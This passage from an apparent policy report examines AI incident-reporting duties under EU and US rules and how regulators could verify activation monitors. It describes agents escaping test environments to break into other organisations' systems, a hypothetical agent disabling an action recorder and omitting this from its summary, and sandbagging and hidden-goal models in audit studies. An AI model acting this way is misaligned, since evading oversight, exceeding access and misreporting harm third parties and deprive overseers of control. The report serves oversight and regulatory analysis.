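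The reviewer can also delete parts of the CV and score it again, as McKenzie and colleagues did when they traced a false alarm to the word "emergency". If deleting the alumni line brings the score below the threshold, the reviewer can vary that line in the next paired test. The reviewer still has to check whether the line changes the decision, because it can affect the score without affecting the answer.

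A sparse autoencoder can list the CV's unfamiliar features. Someone has to name them, usually by looking at other texts that activate them, and a label such as "prestigious college" may be wrong or too narrow. The alarm record should therefore include the texts used to choose the label and the version of the autoencoder. If the company still has the model, it can test the label by suppressing the feature and checking whether the "yes" becomes a "no".

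## When an alarm leads to a report

Even after the CV company confirms that an alarm points to a real fault, the company might not have to tell a regulator. The AI Act requires incidents to be reported when a system has led to certain kinds of harm, and unusual activations alone don't harm anyone. The company may still have to correct its system because of an alarm, and the developer of a general-purpose model may have to revise its Model Report.

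### What counts as a serious incident

Article 3(49) of the Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these results:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
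- serious harm to property or the environment

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains how the Commission interprets this definition for high-risk systems. The Commission took comments on the draft until 7 November 2025, so a final version may differ. The draft's examples of incidents or malfunctions include misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, "unexpected system behaviour" and failure to perform as described in the technical documentation. If the CV company's documentation states that the model judges work experience, a confirmed reliance on colleges would probably be a malfunction. But the Act requires a report only if the malfunction leads to one of the four results.

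For the CV company, the relevant result is a breach of fundamental-rights obligations. The draft interprets this to cover only infringements that significantly interfere with those rights on a large scale. One of its examples is a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender. The draft doesn't specify how many candidates count as a large scale.

Several of the draft's other examples involve hidden proxies. In one, a credit model relies on postcodes and rejects applicants from minority neighbourhoods. In another, a system that rations electricity relies on a proxy for household income. A detector might help a company find reportable incidents of this kind that it would otherwise miss.

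According to the Commission, the threshold is high because authorities would otherwise receive a flow of information that requires no action from them. The hypothetical developer with 10 million interactions a day sends about 108 alarms a day to its reviewers, and only about 8 of them are genuine. If it had to report every alarm, the AI Office would get about 39,000 reports a year from one company. The Office's AI safety team has 38 people, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026).

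### Deadlines and when they start

Article 73 sets the reporting deadlines for high-risk systems. Measure 9.3 of the Code of Practice, in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, sets similar deadlines for the most capable general-purpose models.

| What happened | Article 73 | Measure 9.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
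| Widespread infringement, for example in three EU countries at once | 2 days | No separate deadline |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | 15 days |

These deadlines are outer limits, because Article 73 normally requires a provider to report immediately after establishing that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The 15 days run from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the serious incident. The CV company's 15 days might therefore start when an employer becomes aware of it, although the summary of this deadline in the Commission's draft mentions only the provider's awareness. Under the draft, employers have 24 hours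 to tell the provider about a serious incident they have identified.

Under the Code, the reporting period starts when the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved in an incident. A developer could read about a cyberattack in the news and have no deadline until it connected the attack to its own model. Earlier alarms could help it make that connection.

Article 73 allows an incomplete first report, and the Code doesn't require a full explanation at once either. The first report under the Code covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model's involvement and the response. The root-cause analysis and any related patterns from monitoring can follow in later reports, which are due at least every four weeks until the signatory has resolved the incident. The final report is due within 60 days after that. A developer therefore has more than five days to work out what a cluster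 of strange activations means.

For general-purpose models, the Act requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay" (Article 55) but does not set a number of days. This is the only timetable that binds companies that have not signed the Code. Soares reports that Meta has not signed.

### California and New York

SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. New York's RAISE Act defines an incident in much the same way but allows only 72 hours for the report.

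Most of California's definition requires harm. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and unauthorised access to model weights or loss of control over a model if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. But it also includes a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, even if nobody is hurt. The deception must show a materially increased catastrophic risk and occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it.

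Among these laws' reporting requirements, this last category comes closest to covering what a detector might find. An alarm alone would not be enough, because unusual activations don't establish deception. The developer would need other evidence, such as a log showing that the model hid an action from a monitor.

### What an alarm can require without a serious incident

Article 20 of the AI Act applies to high-risk systems and has a lower threshold than Article 73. A provider that has reason to consider that its system doesn't comply with the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and inform the deployers, even if it doesn't know of a victim. One alarm probably doesn't give the provider such a reason, but a paired test in which changing the college changes the decision might.

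The same article makes an exception to the rule that reports follow harm. If a provider becomes aware that its system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must immediately investigate the causes and inform the market surveillance authority. The risk has to go beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the system's purpose. A detector could therefore lead to a report before anyone has suffered a reportable harm, provided that an investigation of the alarm has found evidence of such a risk. Article 20 is among the rules that apply to recruitment systems from 2 December 2027.

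For general-purpose models, the Code refers to near misses, situations in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. If a firewall stopped an agent from entering another company's network, that would clearly be a near miss. Measure 9.2 doesn't require a separate report on each near miss, but a serious incident report has to include monitoring patterns, which can include data on near misses. In practice, signatories have to record near misses as they happen because they can't know in advance which ones will be connected to an incident.

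If near misses suggest that a model's systemic risks are unacceptable, the signatory has to review its Safety and Security Framework without waiting for the yearly assessment. Near misses are also one example of grounds for updating the Model Report.

### Can a shift in activations require a new Model Report?

Measure 7.6 requires an update when a signatory has "reasonable grounds to believe" that something has materially undermined its justification for accepting the model's risks. One listed example is a material change in the model's propensities.

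The phrase "reasonable grounds" favours acting on internal evidence. A signatory that waited until the model had misbehaved in public would be applying a stricter standard of proof than the measure sets. But an appendix to the Code describes propensities as tendencies to exhibit behaviours or patterns, such as discriminatory bias, collusion with other AI systems and harmful resistance to having its goals changed. Activations are at most evidence of such tendencies. Given how poorly some detectors did on Llama, a shift in anomaly scores is weak evidence until somebody has tested what the model does differently.

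Calling the shift a change in propensities also raises a technical problem. Apart from rounding differences, a model with the same weights computes the same activations whenever it receives the same text. If the scores rise and the developer hasn't updated the model, the model must be receiving different text, perhaps because customers have found a new use for it or because a new tool returns unfamiliar results. Its propensities may be unchanged since release, and the developer may not have seen them under these conditions before.

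Other examples in the measure fit this situation better. One is a material change in how people use the model or build it into products. Another is a development that materially undermines the external validity of the model's evaluations (the extent to which test results predict behaviour outside the test). Suppose a developer gives its model the same 500 tasks twice, once formatted as an evaluation and once disguised as customers' requests. The model's activations clearly distinguish the two versions, and it takes a forbidden shortcut in 1 of the evaluation runs and 30 of the disguised ones. The developer would then have good grounds to believe that its evaluations had understated the risk, whether or not the model had changed since release.

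A confirmed shift in activations is therefore not usually enough by itself to require an update to the Model Report, but a shift combined with a test that finds different behaviour often would be. The report must list conditions that would invalidate its justification, and the occurrence of any of them is a ground for an update. The signatory can therefore make a shift sufficient by listing a specified rise in anomaly scores as one of these conditions. It then can't easily dismiss that rise later as meaningless, but it is also free to leave detectors out of the list.

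An update takes far more work than an incident form. The developer has to repeat its full assessment of systemic risk and give the AI Office access to the new report within five business days of approving it. The measure allows "a reasonable amount of time" for the work but doesn't define that period. A signatory normally has to provide an updated report on its most capable models every six months, so a developer that was unsure about an anomaly could describe it in that report.

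### Following an alarm in the CV system

Suppose that the reviewer of the alarm on 14 March 2028 had tested the line about the alumni network as well as the name of the college. Suppose also that the system went on sale after the high-risk rules began to apply. The company learns about the fault in stages, and the table gives the 15-day deadline that would follow from each date.

| Date | What the company learns | Report due if the clock starts here |
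|---|---|---|
| 14 March | The detector has flagged a CV | 29 March |
| 17 March | Removing the alumni line changes the decision on that CV | 1 April |
| 20 March | College affiliation decided about 20 of one employer's 1,000 CVs that month | 4 April |
| 31 March | Lawyers conclude that the preference unlawfully disadvantages an ethnic group | 15 April |

The Act doesn't define when a provider becomes aware of a serious incident. On 14 March the company knows only that the CV is unusual, and most of the detector's alarms are false, so that date seems too early. By 17 March it knows of a malfunction. But EU discrimination law doesn't protect the graduates of particular colleges, so the company learns of a breach only when it finds that the preference disadvantages a protected group without a good reason. On a literal reading, the reporting period starts on 31 March.

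Under that reading, a company benefits from being slow to consult its lawyers. The duty to report immediately once a causal link is likely doesn't fix this, because it concerns whether the system caused the incident, and the doubt here is whether the harm counts as an incident. The company would be safer sending an incomplete report soon after 20 March. Article 20 also supports reporting early, since by then the company has reason to correct the system, tell the employer, and possibly inform the authority about a risk to fundamental rights.

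It is also unclear whether 20 decisions a month are enough to count as a serious incident. The company could argue that an effect limited to close cases at one employer is not large-scale. An authority could reply that the fault affects about 240 applicants a year and would have continued without the detector. If employers in three EU countries had pasted in similar paragraphs, the company might face a widespread infringement, which must be reported within two days instead of 15.

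The company might blame the employer for changing the instructions. The Commission's draft excludes harm caused by wrong and unexpected use, but includes harm from misuse the provider could reasonably foresee. A company that sells a system with editable instructions should expect employers to edit them, so this defence looks weak.

Once the company has decided to report, it must be careful about repairing the system. Article 73 prohibits investigations that alter the system in ways that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, unless the provider has first informed the authorities. The draft mentions configuration changes, edits to log files and disabling monitoring tools as alterations to consider. Deleting the culture paragraph and then rebuilding the detector's reference set could destroy evidence of why the March CV scored so high. The company can avoid this by saving a copy of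 everything, telling the authority, and then making the repair. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report.

If the company had found the fault in a trial, before any employer relied on the decisions, Article 73 would not require a report. The article has no equivalent of the Code's near miss.

### Following an alarm in a general-purpose model

Suppose a developer gives its coding agent a new tool for managing servers, and its detector flags 12 sessions with similar, unfamiliar activations. Reviewers find nothing wrong in 11 of them. In the other, the agent switched off a program that was recording its actions, then finished its task without any loss to the customer. Its summary didn't mention that it had switched off the program.

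At this point the developer has no serious incident to report in the EU. Measure 9.2 requires signatories to investigate the causes and effects of serious incidents but does not separately require them to investigate an alarm. The developer may still need to investigate, because Measure 3.5 commits it to appropriate monitoring, and it can't judge whether a risk remains acceptable if it ignores the week's most suspicious session.

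It is unclear whether the session is a near miss, because the Code's definition doesn't specify how close to an incident a session must come. An agent without a log could have broken into another network, but this one didn't try to. A cautious developer would record the session as a near miss anyway, because doing so takes almost no effort and the record may become relevant if an incident occurs later.

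The developer then has to look at its Model Report. If the report justifies the risks partly by claiming that the agent doesn't interfere with monitoring, the session is evidence against that justification. The developer should try to reproduce the behaviour on similar tasks. If the agent switches off the recording program in 15 out of 100 attempts, the developer would probably have to update the report. If it never happens again, the developer could reasonably record the result and wait for the regular update.

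California's SB 53 might require a report when EU law doesn't. The agent was working for a real customer, so the exception for evaluations doesn't apply. The developer would have to decide whether switching off the program was deception, since the program may simply have been slowing down the server. It would also have to decide whether the incident showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. SB 53 gives no method for deciding either point.

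Three weeks later, a hospital reports an intrusion into its network, and the developer traces it to one of its own agents. The developer has five days to send an initial report to the AI Office. It must also review the 12 flagged sessions and report any connection to the intrusion. Someone at the AI Office will then probably ask why the developer didn't act on those sessions.

### The Hugging Face breach

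In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software vulnerabilities. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* describes how an agent escaped the test environment onto the internet through an unknown flaw in a server that stores software packages. It then broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, where investigators reconstructed about 17,600 actions. Anthropic later reviewed more than 140,000 of its own evaluation runs and found three cases where its models had accessed other organisations' systems.

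The models were under test, so it isn't obvious that the EU's rules apply. Under the Code, post-market monitoring begins when a model goes on the market, so Measure 3.5 doesn't cover a model that nobody outside the company can use. The commitment to report serious incidents is broader and applies "along the entire model lifecycle", which the Code describes as including development before release. A signatory can therefore be committed to reporting an incident but not to the monitoring that might detect it.

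The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers think this puts testing out of the Act's reach. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* disagrees. The official says that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that they start to apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

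The official's reading makes sense as policy, because the exclusion lets developers experiment freely and an attack on another company's servers is no longer a contained experiment. But the exclusion has no exception for models that escape, and its exception for real-world testing doesn't fit well, since the Act uses that term for planned tests of a system for its intended purpose. The Commission would have a better argument if one of the models involved was already on the market, because the exclusion covers only activity before release. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) considers the Hugging Face breach reportable but warns that future incidents may not be.

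Whether the breach was a serious incident depends on which rules apply. Article 3(49) doesn't mention cyberattacks, so under the Act alone someone would have to show that the breach led to serious harm to property or one of the other listed results. Measure 9.3 of the Code lists cyberattacks, so the answer there is clearer. Under SB 53, a break-in that injured nobody would count only if it caused catastrophic harm or if the models had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls.

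On the official's reading, an alarm while the agent was still inside the test environment would not have triggered any duty to report, even though an alarm could have done the most good then, because OpenAI could have stopped the run. If the EU wants internal detectors to prevent such attacks, it would have to press companies through the rules on risk mitigation and security, because the reporting deadlines start only after the escape.

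### What OpenAI and Anthropic reported

Both companies told the Commission about their incidents before making them public, according to officials quoted in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that OpenAI notified the AI Office of the Hugging Face hack but filed no formal report about RubyGems, an online software registry that its agents had targeted in May. Independent researchers disclosed the RubyGems case and said the agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered vulnerability. OpenAI said the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it couldn't confirm the attempted exploit. It also didn't report an incident in which its agents used a German-language website as an improvised message board.

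Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be interpreting "serious incident" fairly narrowly. The text allows that reading, since agents that post messages on somebody's website don't obviously cause any of the listed harms. But a regulator would want to hear about such events before a larger attack, and a duty based on harm lets the company decide whether to report them.

The AI Office had already asked leading developers about security, outside testing and monitoring after release. On 6 November 2026 it sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said that the Commission had received incident reports but lacked an overall picture. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes her as wanting to know how many incidents there had been, which took place in Europe and which models caused them. She said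 that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and that the companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) adds that the Commission asked how the companies had changed their risk assessments and safety practices, and about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. No rule mentions activation monitoring, but it is relevant to the last question. If a model's written reasoning reveals less, its developer has to tell the AI Office what else it looks at, and the activation probes that OpenAI described in October would be part of an answer.

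### Does better monitoring create more liability?

Because the deadlines depend on awareness, a company that monitors more closely may owe more reports. The CV company finds about 16 affected decisions a month with its detector. A competitor with the same fault that checked only a small random sample of decisions might not find an affected one for months, and would probably not recognise it as part of a pattern. Only the more careful company would then have something to report, and it would have to explain itself to an authority and possibly to rejected applicants.

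Alarms also create evidence that a claimant can use to argue that the company had a warning, if it dismisses an alarm and the fault later harms someone. California has made this kind of argument, alleging that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of its agents' escape. A lawyer could reasonably advise a client to install a detector only if the client has enough staff to review the alarms.

Under the Code's tenth recital, reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing". This should make a signatory more willing to report when it isn't sure a report is required. But the recital doesn't protect the company from the report's contents. It doesn't stop the AI Office from investigating further, and a recital in a voluntary EU code can't bind an American court. SB 53 offers a more practical protection by exempting incident reports from California's public-records law, although the attorney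 general can still use them.

Other rules reduce the incentive to stay ignorant of faults. Article 72 requires providers to collect data actively, so a company that avoided looking for faults could breach that duty even if it never learned of an incident. Measure 9.1 commits signatories to review police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and to tell users and other companies how to report problems. Outsiders may also find an incident first, as the RubyGems case shows, and the developer then has to explain both the incident and its failure to notice or report it. The Code reduces paperwork by letting a signatory combine similar incidents within the reporting period into one report, though Article 73 has no such provision.

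Legislators could remove more of the advantage of not looking for faults by counting the reporting deadline from when a company should have known of an incident, instead of when it knew. This would work well for faults that a routine paired test would reveal, but badly for those that only an activation anomaly detector might find, because nobody can yet say what a reasonable detector would have caught. For those, it would make more sense to let companies share confirmed anomalies with the AI Office before any harm occurs, with a guarantee that the Office won't use the disclosure itself as grounds for a fine. The guarantee shouldn't cover a company that then leaves the fault in place.

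## How a regulator could check that a monitor works

Suppose that in 2029 the CV company tells the national authority that its detector scores all 10,000 CVs a month, catches about 80% of those the model judged for the wrong reason, and sends every alarm to a reviewer. The authority needs a different check for each claim, because the detector could be skipping one employer's CVs or catching almost nothing, and the reviewer could be closing alarms without reading them.

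| What the company claims | How to check it | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The detector scores every CV | Compare the logs with the employers' own counts | Whether the scores mean anything |
| The tested detector is the one in use | Signed proof of the software that the server has loaded | Whether some CVs go to another server |
| It catches faults | Seeded tests and models with planted behaviours | Kinds of fault that nobody planted |
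| It still works after an update | Replay of cases that the authority holds | Faults that the update introduced |
| Someone acts on the alarms | Follow seeded cases through to the repair | Alarms unlike the seeded ones |

### Does the detector run on all the traffic?

A monitoring plan describes what a company intends to do. The European Commission says developers of general-purpose models also submit safety frameworks, Model Reports and serious incident reports to the AI Office through its EU SEND platform. An authority can't establish from these descriptions that a detector was running on a given day, but it can do so from logs if it has something to compare them with.

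In the CV case, the employers know how many CVs they sent. If they sent 10,000 in May and the company's log contains 9,400 scores, 600 CVs went unmonitored, perhaps because the detector failed on long ones. The authority should compare the figures for each employer, because a 10% gap in the total could mean that one of the ten employers isn't covered at all. It could also ask for a hash of each day's log that evening, so that the company can't fill in missing scores later.

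It is harder to prove that the detector in use is the one the authority tested. One technique is remote attestation, in which a security chip in the server computes a hash of the software as it loads and signs the hash with a key that never leaves the chip. The authority first sends a random number for the chip to include in the signed message, so the company can't reuse an earlier answer. If the hash matches that of the tested version, the authority knows that server has loaded the tested version. The hash must also cover the model's weights, the reference set's average and covariance matrix, and the threshold, because raising the threshold from 4,420 to 6,000 would stop the detector from raising alerts without changing the program.

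The company could still send some CVs to a different server, so the authority needs the counts as well. An easier check is to run the same 50 CVs through the tested copy and the live system and compare the scores, allowing for rounding. A company using a weaker detector in the live system would have to recognise those 50 CVs to avoid being caught. If the company rents its model, the model's developer would have to cooperate in either check.

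### The arithmetic of seeded tests

In a seeded test, the authority inserts cases it knows to be anomalous into the monitored traffic and counts the alarms. If the detector misses a share p of such cases, and the cases are independent, the probability that it catches all n of them is

(1 − p)^n

A detector that misses 5% of cases has a 0.95^59, or about 4.9%, chance of catching all 59 cases in a test, and a detector that misses more has a lower chance. If a detector catches all 59, the authority can therefore be 95% confident that its miss rate is below 5%. A test with 58 cases is slightly too small, because the chance would be 5.1%. Showing with the same confidence that the miss rate is below 1% takes 299 cases, all of them caught.

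Good detectors will often fail a test that requires a perfect score. A detector that misses 2% of cases is well within a 5% limit, but it has only a 30% chance of catching all 59 test cases. The authority can allow a few misses if it uses more cases.

| Misses allowed | Cases needed to show a miss rate below 5% | Cases needed to show a miss rate below 1% | Chance that a detector with a 2% miss rate passes the 5% test |
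|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 | 30% |
| 1 | 93 | 473 | 44% |
| 2 | 124 | 628 | 55% |

The CV company claims its detector catches only 80%, so it would fail all of these tests. For a tool that selects CVs for paired testing, checking whether the claim is true is more useful. If the detector catches 80 of 100 seeded CVs, the 95% confidence interval for its true catch rate runs from about 71% to 87%.

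These figures assume independent cases, and an authority in a hurry can easily break that assumption. Suppose it writes six CVs and turns them into 59 by changing names and dates. If the detector either catches every version of a CV or misses every version, the authority has tested only six cases. Catching all six is compatible with a miss rate of up to 39%.

A detector that flags every CV would also catch all 59 seeded CVs, so the authority has to look at false alarms too. If the company usually gets about 116 alarms a month and gets 1,000 during the test, it has probably lowered the threshold for the test. Spreading 299 seeded CVs over a year would make this tactic harder, because the company would have to keep the threshold low and review far more alarms all year.

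The authority can use the same arithmetic to check coverage. If it picks 299 CVs at random from the employers' records and finds a score for each, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of CVs went unscored.

### Where the seeded cases come from

For a known fault, such as the preference for a college's alumni network, the authority can write CVs for borderline candidates and include a line about the network in each. It can then keep the CVs for which removing that line changes the decision.

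If nobody knows of a fault, the authority has to create one. It could train a copy of the model to favour graduates of an invented college, then fit the detector to trusted CVs run on that copy and count how many of the favoured CVs it flags. Johnston and colleagues planted faults in a similar way for their research, as did Keenan and colleagues. The authority should also include copies that it trained on harmless material, without telling the company which copies have the fault. If the detector raises as many alarms on the harmless copies, it is reacting to the extra training rather than to the fault. The test requires the model's weights, which an authority can download for an open model and which the AI Office can request for a closed one.

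Seeding live traffic creates problems for other people. An employer might invite an invented applicant to an interview, so someone has to withdraw the seeded CVs before recruiters act on them. EU product law already allows market surveillance authorities to acquire samples under a cover identity, but it is unclear whether this power extends to submitting fake job applications.

The authority should keep some of its test cases and rerun them whenever the company changes the model, the instructions or the reference set. If a seeded CV scores above the threshold in March and below it in May, either the company has fixed the fault or the detector now treats the fault as normal. A paired test on the same CV can show which happened.

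### Failures that nobody thought to plant

The main objection to seeded tests is that they cover only failures someone has thought of. A detector could catch all 299 seeded cases and still miss the fault that eventually does harm. The 95% confidence applies only to the kinds of case the authority sampled, and the authority cannot sample faults that no one has imagined.

Research on planted faults suggests this limitation matters in practice. In the tests by Keenan and colleagues, an auditor who planted only the tag could have approved a Mahalanobis detector that was nearly useless against the biography. Planted faults may also be easier to find than accidental ones, since the tag became easier to detect when the researchers trained the fault in more thoroughly.

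Researchers have also used planted behaviours to test human auditors. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded, but the fourth, which could query the model but had no access to its weights or training data, failed. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained some of five models to underperform on purpose in certain conditions. A second team couldn't reliably tell these models from the others, even though it knew what kind of fault to look for.

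Access to the model's internals seems to help, but these auditors could choose their methods and change them when something looked odd. A monitor applies one fixed calculation to every case, so it could well do worse on a fault that nobody anticipated.

An authority can reduce the problem by testing with undisclosed kinds of fault, chosen by people who didn't help build the detector. It can also use real incidents, which nobody designed to be detectable. For example, if OpenAI still has the model versions behind the Hugging Face attack, it could replay that run and see when a detector would have raised an alarm. The authority should also publish a separate result for each kind of fault. "59 of 59 hidden triggers, 21 of 59 biased decisions" is more informative than an average and harder to mistake for a guarantee about other kinds of fault.

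### Does anyone act on the alarms?

The authority can also track what happens to its seeded cases after the detector flags them. Suppose it inserts 100 CVs with the college fault. The detector flags 80, the reviewer recognises the fault in 60 of those, and 45 of those reach someone who can change the system. The company could accurately report an 80% detection rate, although the monitoring as a whole worked in only 45% of cases.

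Airports test their security staff in much the same way. Software inserts images of weapons into X-ray scans of real bags and records whether the screener reacts. As at an airport, the reviewer mustn't know which cases are seeded, and there shouldn't be too many of them. The CV company's reviewer normally finds a genuine fault in about one alarm in seven. With 80 seeded alarms in the same month, one alarm in two would contain a fault, and the reviewer would probably look harder than usual.

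Records of ordinary alarms can show how long the company takes to review them, how many remain unexplained and what the company changed afterwards. If the company confirmed 50 alarms in a year and changed nothing, the authority should ask why.

Employees may know things that the records leave out. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that the Commission reserves the right to interview AI companies' staff during investigations. According to PPC Land, the Commission's whistleblower tool accepts anonymous reports from people who work with providers, while its complaint channels require a name and contact details. A reviewer who has to close 300 alarms a day could use the tool to report that workload to the AI Office.

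### What the AI Office has asked for

The AI Office's first step was to send information requests to more than 30 providers of general-purpose models in August 2026. Some of the questions were about monitoring models already on the market.

The sources disagree about when the AI Office sent its first requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August, and as a lawyer who represents providers he was in a position to know. Mondaq gives 29 August, but that can't be right, because Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) had already reported the requests on 26 August. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, posted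 about the enforcement that weekend, and that the Commission confirmed the number of companies on 1 September.

In TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Virkkunen says that the requests about safety went to about ten companies with the most advanced models, and those about copyright and training data to about 20. According to Mondaq, the safety requests covered security, independent external evaluations and monitoring after release. The requests were headed "Simple request for information", but a provider that ignores one or gives misleading answers risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover.

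The Commission hasn't published the questions or the replies, so the public can't tell whether any company mentioned activations. The Office can learn from a written reply that a company claims to run activation probes on all agent traffic, but not how many attacks the probes miss.

If the replies are inadequate, the Office can evaluate a model itself, although the European Commission's text of Article 92 requires it to consult the board of national representatives first. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building secure test environments so that it doesn't have to rely on what providers say. Under the European Commission's Regulation 2026/1755, a case that the Commission closed on the basis of incomplete, incorrect or misleading information can be reopened.

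The follow-up so far has concerned the escaped agents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports, citing press coverage from October, that the Office wrote to the two companies because it thought the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* also says the Commission contacted the companies in October, so the questions of 6 November may have been a second round. Bloomberg's unnamed sources expected formal proceedings in December 2026 or January 2027. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing both companies' replies.

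### Staffing at the AI Office

In July 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the evaluation unit's staff at 36. tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama* gives 37 officials for the same unit, known as A3. Virkkunen gave the Commission's slightly higher figure in a reply to a member of the European Parliament, saying that the safety unit had over 40 of the AI Office's more than 140 staff, most of them with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). AP describes 38 people as an addition to the Office, but these may be the same unit, since the number is so close to the others.

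A unit of forty people could do some seeded testing. If checking one company's monitor took three people two months, checking ten companies once a year would occupy five people full time, or an eighth of the unit. But the unit also has to read Model Reports, follow up incidents and examine the models. It would also need people who can train a model with a hidden fault, whom AI companies also want to hire.

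The unit has had trouble hiring. According to tportal, it had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025. A Pour Demain report, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, found the planned staffing inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

More staff wouldn't prevent every delay. The New Indian Express's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reports that the EU took months to test Anthropic's model Mythos because of US export control orders. If a regulator tests a monitor months late, the company may have already replaced the detector and the model.

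The Office can also bring in independent experts to carry out evaluations. Regulation 2026/1755 lets the Commission keep a standing list of them and appoint members of the AI Act's scientific panel directly, which would save time when an incident requires an urgent check. The experts would still need access and a test to run.

### Outside auditors

Private auditors could do some of this work. In Illinois, SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. California's AB 1405 provides for a registry of auditors. Under the White House accord of September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to internal controls and an external auditor. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

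No audit standard appears to specify how to test a monitor that reads activations. ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation, requires a company to decide what it will monitor and how. An auditor can check that the company followed its plan, but the company could pass with a detector that misses most faults.

The EU is still settling who is qualified to evaluate the models. In June 2026 the European Commission invited experts to a workshop on the qualifications and independence of external evaluators. According to TVN24, Virkkunen said the Commission had sent companies guidance on how to conduct such evaluations along with its August requests. A monitor needs a separate check because it has its own threshold and reference set and can fail even when the model has passed every test.

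An audit standard for monitors could leave the type of detector open and require the auditor to report the share of traffic scored, the miss rate and number of cases for each kind of seeded fault, the false-positive rate, the time between alarm and review, and the versions tested. A buyer or regulator could then compare a probe with an anomaly detector, or with a language model that reads conversations.

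The company's own choices would still affect these numbers. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* that providers still partly define key terms in the rules the Office enforces, such as what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them. For a monitor, the auditor would have to state who decided what counts as an anomaly and why the threshold was set where it is. She also mentions a Hungarian proposal to place EU safety teams inside the companies. Such a team could watch reviewers handle alarms as they arrive, which an annual audit can't do.

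### Tests that companies can prepare for

A company that knows how a regulator will test its monitor can raise the monitor's score without making the monitor better. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the idea in economics that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim for it. If the authority published its 299 seeded CVs, the company could tune the detector to catch those particular CVs. This would take little effort, since Feng and colleagues removed nearly all of their monitor's false alarms on Swahili by adding 20 conversations to its data.

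Targets for reviewers have the same weakness. If the authority requires the company to review 95% of alarms within 24 hours, the company can meet the target by hiring reviewers, raising the threshold until few alarms remain, or closing alarms unread. The authority would have to check the miss rate and the quality of the reviews as well as the waiting times.

Keeping the test secret prevents some of this, but it makes the result harder to contest. Suppose the authority announces that the detector missed 12 of 59 cases. The company may suspect that the model handled those 12 normally and that no alarm was needed, but it can't prove it without seeing them.

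For general-purpose models, Regulation 2026/1755 offers a partial solution. Before the Commission imposes a fine, the provider gets at least 21 days to respond to the preliminary findings. A limited number of named outside lawyers and technical experts working for the provider can normally see the documents in the Commission's file without redactions if they don't pass them on. They could check whether the 12 cases were fair without showing them to the engineers who tune the detector. But this access doesn't cover the Commission's internal documents, which might include a test set written by the AI Office.

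The authority could reasonably publish the kinds of fault, the number of cases and the pass mark in advance, and keep only the cases secret. After each test, it could release the used cases and write new ones. Writing 299 new cases each time is expensive, but releasing the old ones would let companies and researchers debate whether they were realistic.

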